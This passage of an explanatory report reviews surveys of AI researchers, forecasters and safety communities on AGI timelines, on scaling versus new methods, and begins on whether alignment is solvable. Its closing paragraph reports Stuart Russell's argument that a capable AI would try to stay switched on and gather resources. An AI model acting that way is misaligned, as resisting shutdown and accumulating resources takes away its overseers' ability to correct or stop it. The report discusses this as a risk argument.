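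*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported those of 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, which left 1,580 respondents after they removed people they had invited by mistake.

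| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year, all tasks (HLMI) | 50% year, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2059 figure comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*; the later journal article has 2060.

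In eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT launched. The organisers also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the old and new venues gave almost the same date, so the expansion does not explain the drop.

Over the same year, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple code, became only one year earlier on average, and 11 became later. Dates that are already close have less room to move, so the two results are compatible. But they suggest that part of the 13-year shift came from a general sense that AI was speeding up rather than from reassessing particular abilities. ChatGPT was major news, so a large revision is not in itself a sign of a cascade.

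The fourth round's results were 21 months old when they were published. If researchers have kept revising their forecasts at the pace of 2023 and 2024, their 50% year would now be in the early 2030s. This is an extrapolation, not a survey result, but it is a reason not to quote 2042 as researchers' current view.

### Why the same researchers also say 2098

The table's last column comes from a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet in the fourth round, the 50% year for full automation was 56 years later than the one for HLMI.

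AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap is not due to different kinds of people answering them. The gap is clearer in the raw answers from 2023, where the median estimate of the chance that machines would be able to do all tasks within 20 years was 30%, compared with 2% for all occupations.

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause, but the questions differ in ways that could matter. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people thinking about "tasks" in general. Some respondents may also think that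 an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for the result, which is a reasonable view, although the survey's definitions largely rule it out.

AI Impacts also asked about HLMI in two ways that should give consistent answers, because both concern the same event. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second. AI Impacts averages the two to get the well-known date of 2047.

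People with a settled view would give roughly the same date in either version. Many respondents seem to have made up their estimates on the spot, which is understandable, since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Very few seem to be repeating a date they learned from colleagues. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that AI researchers as a whole have talked themselves into a shared timeline or carefully worked one out.

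How near AGI appears depends partly on which result people publicise. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the date for occupations. He got 2073 when he combined the two questions and took the median of the individual curves instead of their mean. He was unsure that the median was the better choice, but more confident that a single date is misleading. In his analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

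The trend is more reliable than any single date. Both the task and the occupation forecasts have moved earlier in each round since 2022. In 2023, even the longer of the two HLMI forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years. But the forecast wait for occupations is still much longer than the wait for tasks. It was 2.7 times as long in 2016 and about four times as long in 2024.

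### Who did not answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to the fourth round did not reply. Low response rates are normal for surveys sent to many people. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace cites a review in which the expected response rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%, and another large survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate. A low rate distorts the result only if the people who did not reply hold different views from those who did.

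In 2023 the organisers tried to prevent this by offering participants $50 and mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how far members of the AI safety community could have tilted the results.

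Most of the known gaps in the sample suggest that a more representative one would give earlier dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they expect HLMI sooner. Researchers at frontier labs are probably under-represented too, according to Portfolio, because their employers publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts uses to build its list. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, but citation counts did not predict people's dates.

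None of these checks, including the vague invitation, can correct for who chose to become an AI researcher in the first place. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

### A panel that expects AGI around mid-century

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited a panel of prominent experts and questions them repeatedly, instead of writing to everybody who has published. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and to members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey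 and explained their reasoning in writing, so they probably thought harder than people filling in a quick questionnaire.

The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

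The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance that it happens by 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40%, and by 2039 from 25% to 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians of separate answers, but it shows that people who quote 2050 as the experts' 50% year make AGI sound nearer than the experts did.

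The forecast is also about a future vote, not directly about the technology. An expert who thinks AGI will exist in 2040, but expects colleagues to take five years to admit it, should answer 2045. The institute uses such questions because they can eventually be scored, whereas there is no agreed test for AGI. The drawback is that panelists have to predict what other panelists will believe, which a survey meant to reveal independent judgement would ideally avoid.

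The institute misinterpreted the answers to an earlier question of this kind. In the panel's first wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that point, choose each as the best match. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed why a predicted share of votes for a scenario is not the probability of that scenario.

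Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23% and might give that answer, but the first is sure that most of the panel will not choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance that most of it will. The institute corrected the report but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this error because it asks for the probability of a majority.

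Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. A co-author replied that panelists only had to choose the closest scenario, and that some of them thought the slow one had already arrived. If experts disagree about what AI can do now, that explains some of their disagreement about 2030.

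### Groups that expect it much sooner

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, and do them better and more cheaply than people. The 59 who agreed to share their answers each gave a year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely to exist. The median was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045.

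The guest list explains part of this. People who think AGI is distant have less reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and those who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and go to other meetings. One critic from within the field complained that the organisers had partly chosen guests who shared a set of ideas and had asked them to read memos by its leading figures, so the survey answers would reflect those same ideas. The organisers accepted that the group was selected, but thought the memos had little influence, since many guests probably answered before reading them. The critic was mainly objecting to the survey's questions on priorities, but the choice of guests matters just as much for its questions on timelines.

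National security professionals give similar dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026, many with experience in the US defence and state departments. The median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. The institute's summary gives these dates without defining AGI, which makes them hard to compare with other forecasts. The survey offers only limited support from outside the AI field, because 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and officials who had never dealt with AI might have answered differently. The project's partner was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

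Lab executives predict even earlier dates. According to Murphy and colleagues, they expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In October 2026, Hassabis estimated that it was two to three years away, which falls at the late end of that range.

The most recent survey also produced short timelines. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Of these, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. The sample is small, and anybody who had contributed to an AI paper or preprint qualified. Still, about two-thirds accepted the first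 of the three beliefs, that AGI is at most about five years away.

### How much the definitions explain

If definitions were behind the gaps, harder targets would have later dates. They do not.

| Group | When asked | What has to happen | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task, physical work included, more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Nearly all desk work, at up to five times the human cost; most of the panel agrees | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
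| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as the expert panel | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | More than 90% of jobs, physical work included, more cheaply than people | 2033 |

HLMI is harder to reach than the panel's AGI in most respects, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet published researchers, answering 16 months before the panel, gave HLMI the earlier date. The panel's definition adds some requirements, such as beating the best professionals and persuading a majority of experts. These could explain a difference of several years, but only if they outweigh everything that makes HLMI harder.

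The 17-year gap between safety leaders and the expert panel is also too wide for their different definitions to explain easily. Some of the safety leaders commented that physical work made their dates later, and one estimated that a question about computer jobs alone would have made the date one to three years earlier. Limiting their question to desk work, as the panel's was, would therefore widen the gap.

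The 2016 survey allows a cleaner test because everybody answered the same questions. Respondents with a first degree from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those with one from North America put it 74 years away. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. Many of those who studied in Asia had since moved abroad. Seniority and citation counts made no detectable difference. The regional gap appeared again in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

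The size of the regional gap depended on the question. Asian and North American graduates differed by less than six months on when AI would be able to drive a truck, by about ten years on when it would be able to do a surgeon's job, and by 64 years on the automation of all occupations. Researchers from both regions had read much the same papers, and they agreed where those papers offered clear evidence. There was little evidence on the most abstract question, and background seems to have influenced their answers. The cause may be culture, habits in answering surveys or different ideas of what human work involves, but the survey cannot show which.

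### Disagreement within and between the groups

Forecasts often differ more within a group than the typical dates differ between groups. Among researchers who gave a year in 2023 by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ran from 2030 to 2073. That 43-year spread is much wider than the nine-year gap between the researchers' latest date and the safety leaders' median. About one in seven of these researchers named 2030 or earlier, so short timelines are not limited to the AI safety community.

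The latest year that any of the safety leaders named was 2045, while about half the researchers in the AI Impacts survey had named 2043 or later. The two surveys used different definitions and took place more than two years apart, but a random sample of researchers would almost always include someone from the half of the field that expects AGI later. Selection, shared reasoning or social pressure could each explain why the later dates are missing.

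The range from 2031 to 2036 describes how far safety leaders' 50% years differ from each other, and each person may still be very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, gave an 80% range for superintelligence of 2027 to 2195. The expert panel's range of 2039 to 2065 instead describes how unsure the median expert is, so comparing the two ranges directly would make safety leaders look far more confident than the survey shows.

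Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the expert panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. On one question, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%. The forecasts would differ less if the experts had pressured each other to agree.

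Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on the panel gave similar forecasts, and the small differences between them were rarely statistically significant. However, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical than frontier-lab staff that AI would set off explosive growth by automating AI research. Both findings can be right, because the panel's industry category is much broader than the frontier labs. Together they suggest that working at a frontier lab or belonging to the AI safety community predicts a person's timeline better than their profession does. By the test of whether a person's view could have been predicted in advance, agreement within those two groups should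 count for less.

Superforecasters are the closest thing to an outside check on the experts. In 2025 they expected slightly less progress than the experts did. By spring 2026 the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance was three years earlier, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. This shift among outsiders is better evidence than another lab's forecast, unless the outsiders got their views from the labs. They may also agree with the experts for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that forecasters who expected similar effects often disagreed deeply about why. For example, some attributed the rush to build data centres to a bubble and others to real gains from AI agents.

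### Where the agreement stops

Most of these groups expect AGI this century, and those that have answered more than once have moved towards earlier dates or larger effects. Only 4% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought that AGI was impossible. The expert panel's average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose only slightly over nine months, from 7.9 to 8.1 on a ten-point scale, and about three-quarters of all participants stayed within a point of their first answer. A group caught up in enthusiasm would probably have moved further. But the expectation of AGI this century depends on how the question is worded, because published researchers' date for automating every occupation was 2098.

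There is no general agreement that AGI will probably arrive within five years. Lab executives say it will, as do most of the researchers in the Cybernews survey. The median national security professional and the median safety leader put the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving slightly later than that, but well within ten years. Among the safety leaders, 73% put it at 2035 or earlier. The expert panel and the superforecasters put the chance of AGI below 50% even within ten years. The median national security professional was 90% sure of AGI by 2040, while the median panel expert's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039.

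AI researchers do not seem to think their field has a settled view either. When the 2023 survey asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said not much, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot.

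## Do researchers think scaling current methods will lead to AGI?

Many researchers seem to expect AGI but doubt that scaling will produce it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers whether AGI is inevitable. Of these, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Researchers are much more doubtful in surveys that ask whether current methods will be enough, though how doubtful depends on what they take "scaling" and "current" to mean.

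### The survey behind the 76% figure

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Sceptics quote this number more often than any other. AAAI (2025) surveyed its wider community to accompany a March 2025 report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. Of the 475 people who took part, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students.

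The 76% may be based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

Taken literally, the AGI question is about whether scale alone would turn the systems of early 2025 into AGI. A researcher who expected AGI to come from ten more years of improvements to neural networks would answer no, but would answer yes if they took the question to be about the whole line of research. The panel's report favoured the broader reading and took the result as doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms" are sufficient.

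Journalists also reworded the survey's finding. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models. IBM's *Beyond big models* reported that most researchers think deep learning alone isn't enough. The survey question mentioned neither language models nor deep learning. A reader who saw all these versions might think that several surveys had reached similar conclusions, but they all described the same one.

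"Current approaches" were also changing while the panel worked, because OpenAI had released o1, the first widely used model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. Live Science described model releases that appeared to stagnate and a rumoured GPT-5 that had never appeared. The 76% figure reflects what this group thought before the advances of 2026, and nobody has asked them the same question since.

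The group had its own leanings too. Many AAAI members work on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules and was the main rival of neural networks for decades. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Most of these people (79%) said reasoning was relevant to their own research. They know a lot about the weaknesses of neural networks, but they would also like their own methods to matter.

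### A smaller survey from October 2026

Cybernews asked 103 researchers about methods as well as dates. Playtech reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. Those percentages correspond to 54, 20 and 27 people. Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, the margin of error on the 52.4% would be nearly ten percentage points either way.

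The 76% and 52% figures, from surveys 18 months apart, do not establish that the share of doubters fell. The first is the share who thought success was unlikely, and the second is the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary. The respondents also differed, with more than half of AAAI's in North America, compared with about a fifth of those in the Cybernews survey. The later result does show that doubts about current methods persisted through at least the first nine months of 2026.

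The Cybernews answers also show that people can expect AGI soon without believing that scaling will be enough. About 68 respondents put AGI at most five years away, and 54 said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 said both. Presumably most of them expect the breakthrough soon, which is a coherent view but differs from Eric Schmidt's San Francisco consensus.

Twenty-three people said that AGI already existed, but only 20 said that current methods are sufficient. At least three people therefore said that AGI had arrived but did not say that the methods that produced it were enough. These answers are hard to reconcile, though those people may have had a more demanding kind of AGI in mind when they answered the second question.

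### What each stage of training adds

The scaling debate began with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers measure progress by the pretraining loss (or log-perplexity), which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

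*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues then working with OpenAI, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as computing power C grows, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05. Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Believers in scaling were impressed by how predictably the curve continued, and sceptics by how much computing power each improvement required. The law describes only the loss, not which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

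Developers next use reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks with answers they can check, such as mathematics problems. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that this practice teaches a model to try out hypotheses, check its work and backtrack from errors. These habits make it worth using more computation at answer time, since a model that can't notice its own mistakes gains little from thinking for longer.

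Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several models with their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
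| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model at its launch in February 2025, was the clearest test of larger-scale pretraining. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 gained more than 15 points with no improvement in pretraining loss, and o3 gained 22. Because o1 introduced reinforcement learning and answer-time computation together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. Anthropic's models offer a hint of those separate effects. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but the score rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140 with the version that could reason at length.

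These figures help to explain sceptics' views in early 2025. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. He had a point about pretraining, where loss fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.902 for o3 two years later. That may be partly because OpenAI chose to build cheaper models, since it priced GPT-4o well below GPT-4. But total capability was growing faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when the labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

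Then pretraining sped up. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare confirmation from inside a closed lab. The losses were measured on code from OpenAI's codebase, so they are better evidence about programming than about other subjects, but they show that pretraining had not reached its limit in 2025.

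### Whether better algorithms count as scaling

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) challenges the view that these gains came from scaling. Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made a similar statement on the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed.

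McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. He said this while arguing that regulators should lower their computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules. This makes the claim more credible than ordinary marketing, although Anthropic does have a commercial reason to advertise its efficiency.

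An outside estimate supports this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after. A lab could train much better models each year without buying more chips. Many researchers therefore speak of "effective" computing power, or the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithm uses them.

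Whether this counts as scaling depends partly on the definition. If scaling means applying more chips and data to a fixed method, most recent progress came from something else, and the AAAI majority was right to doubt that scale alone would suffice. If it means raising effective computing power, the labs have been scaling all along. But if every new algorithm counts as scaling, predicting that scaling will work only means predicting that research on neural networks will continue to succeed.

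The two causes are also difficult to separate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, describes how the transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. The transformer's advantage grows with model size, so part of its benefit exists only because people built larger models. The essay also mentions a 2022 correction to Kaplan's advice on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. Following the corrected advice, labs trained smaller models on more text and got better results with the same computing power. This algorithmic gain came from learning how to scale properly.

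People can also disagree about what counts as a fundamental breakthrough. Some researchers consider the transformer one, while others see it as another way of arranging a neural network, and the reasoning models of 2024 divide them similarly. Two respondents to the Cybernews survey could therefore expect the same inventions between now and AGI, yet one could tick "breakthrough needed" and the other "current methods are sufficient".

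### The case that something is missing

Three of the best-known sceptics accept that current systems are impressive but disagree about what those systems lack. Yann LeCun thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes of data through the eyes. That is roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that machines should learn from video and other sensory data to predict how the world changes, in terms more abstract than individual pixels. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company based on this idea, so he now has a financial interest in the answer too.

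Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate what people would say, not to predict what will happen when they act. They have no goal in the world outside the text, and they do not keep learning from experience after training, as a person does in a new job. The AAAI panel also listed this inability to keep learning as a weakness, along with poor long-term planning and the lack of an organised memory of past events, according to The Decoder.

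The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable on problems too different from their training examples and need to be combined with symbolic methods. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that the newest models did better when they could run computer code, which is a symbolic tool. If he is right, the labs have already adopted part of his approach while calling it scaling. His critics can reply that the neural network writes the code and decides when to use it, so the hard part is still learned.

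These remedies conflict. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on hand-coded human knowledge, which is close to the opposite of what Marcus recommends. LeCun wants machines to learn a great deal by watching, whereas the AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI says that passively watching video does not teach a system how to act. These differences make it unlikely that the sceptics simply copied one another, so their agreement that something is missing is stronger evidence. However, each of them says that the missing part is the thing he has spent his career on.

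### The case that prediction is enough

The strongest recent case for the other side is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). It argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. On this view, o1's results do not count against pretraining, because reinforcement learning needed a pretrained model to work with. Pachocki also ties abilities to levels of loss, according to the Free Press Journal's summary in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems began to arrive one after another.

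The mathematical results are hard to reconcile with some of the older objections. In 2025 Russell described current networks as having to represent many concepts "essentially as a glorified lookup table", but a lookup table can't supply a proof that nobody has written yet. The results bear much less on LeCun's or Sutton's objections, because mathematics requires no body and its answers are unusually easy to check. Pathways AI argues that developers can extend the training to more fields, and notes that R1 backtracks and reconsiders when it writes stories, though its developers had not rewarded it for writing them. This shows that the habit carries over to stories, but not that it improves them.

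Pachocki's thresholds also have a weakness, which he largely concedes. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the list so far describes the past. His one forecast is that further transformative abilities will appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, although he does not know what they will be. Getting there from 0.76 would take a lab about five or six months at the 2026 pace, or around three years at the earlier pace. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* lists other limits that the post acknowledges, including that no one knows the lowest achievable loss.

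Even OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in both research and computing power, rather than to scale alone. Pachocki and Kaplan, who work for rival companies and disagree about how useful the loss is as a measure, both treat new ideas as part of the explanation. Researchers disagree about whether the ideas still needed resemble those of the past few years, which research teams found while improving systems that already worked, or whether at least one will require starting again.

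### When neural networks were the rejected method

Most of the field has already given up on neural networks once. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify its inputs. In its most basic form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the perceptron eventually to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence.

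In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights have severe limits. In the simplest example, a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights a and b and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must output "no" when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must output "yes" when either input alone is 1, so a and b must each exceed t. Then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so any weights that work for the other cases wrongly produce a "yes" when both inputs are 1.

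A second layer solves the problem easily. Researchers knew this at the time, but they lacked a good way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert judged that extending the approach to more layers would prove sterile, though they presented this as an intuition rather than a theorem.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He found that the mathematical proof usually said to have ended neural network research left room for argument and did not settle the debate on its own. Symbolic AI was establishing itself as a discipline and competing for the same money and students. Its supporters treated a proof about single-layer networks as a verdict on all neural networks, and funding and researchers moved away. Papert later acknowledged some hostility behind the work,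 and concern that neural networks were diverting resources. A minority kept working on neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method of training several layers at once, and networks trained this way eventually overtook symbolic methods on most tasks that both had attempted.

The episode shows that experts can draw a much broader conclusion than is justified from a correct result about one version of a method, and that careers and funding can then make that conclusion persist. Something similar may have happened in 2025, when sound evidence that pretraining gains had slowed was taken to mean that the entire approach was a dead end.

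But the case is a limited precedent. It is famous because the rejected method later succeeded, and the many methods that were rightly rejected have no such histories. The sceptics of 1969 were also largely right about the near future. Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then, and Rosenblatt's admirers had promised too much. Neural networks now have the money, students and prestige, so someone working on an unfashionable alternative could cite Olazaran just as fairly as a believer in scaling could.

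### Agreement on a word

In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus" in the field. Because everybody uses the term AGI, people assume they share a goal, although they disagree about what AGI means and which kinds of intelligence matter. These disagreements then go unexamined. The paper recommends that researchers name more specific goals, pursue several of them, and involve more people in choosing them.

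O'Donovan and colleagues point out that their survey did not define AGI, so the 51% who called it inevitable may have had quite different things in mind. The AAAI survey also casts doubt on AGI as a common goal. When asked to choose, 77% of its respondents preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and only 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

People who believe in near-term AGI can fairly reply that a prediction can be meaningful even if the term's boundaries are vague. An AI that could do every job in an office would satisfy most definitions, and people who expect one by 2030 disagree with people who don't, whether or not they call it AGI. Surveys can also supply a definition, as AI Impacts does.

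The word "scaling" can cause the opposite problem, making people seem to disagree when they expect the same events. A survey could avoid both problems by describing a system instead of using these labels. It might ask whether a transformer that learns by predicting text and by reinforcement learning, and that stops learning when it is released, will be able to do a software engineer's whole job by 2030. A follow-up could ask the same question about a system that keeps learning after release. If many people changed their answer, that would show they think continual learning is the missing breakthrough.

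## Do researchers think alignment can be solved?

The large surveys of AI researchers ask how important alignment is, how hard it is and how likely a catastrophe is, but not whether anyone can solve it. Such a question would be difficult to word, because people who say that alignment is solvable may mean any of four things:

1. Some method exists, whether or not anyone ever finds it, for making AI more capable than people reliably do what they intend.
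2. Researchers can find such a method before somebody builds AGI.
3. Today's techniques, with ordinary refinements, will be enough. They include training on human feedback, testing models for misbehaviour and monitoring their reasoning.
4. Labs that are competing with each other will probably find a method and use it.

Anyone who thinks alignment is impossible in principle has to reject all four. But someone can believe that a solution exists and still reject the rest, perhaps because they expect the research to take 50 years and AGI only five, or because they think a lab that stopped to do the research would lose to one that didn't. The AI community is often said to believe that technical work can make AGI-level systems safe in time. That would require a solution before AGI, so evidence that one exists in principle does little to support this belief.

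### How hard researchers think the problem is

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* quotes an argument from Stuart Russell to ask about alignment. Russell's concern is that machines will be very good at achieving objectives that leave out something people value, not that they will become conscious. A capable system would also try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with almost any task.

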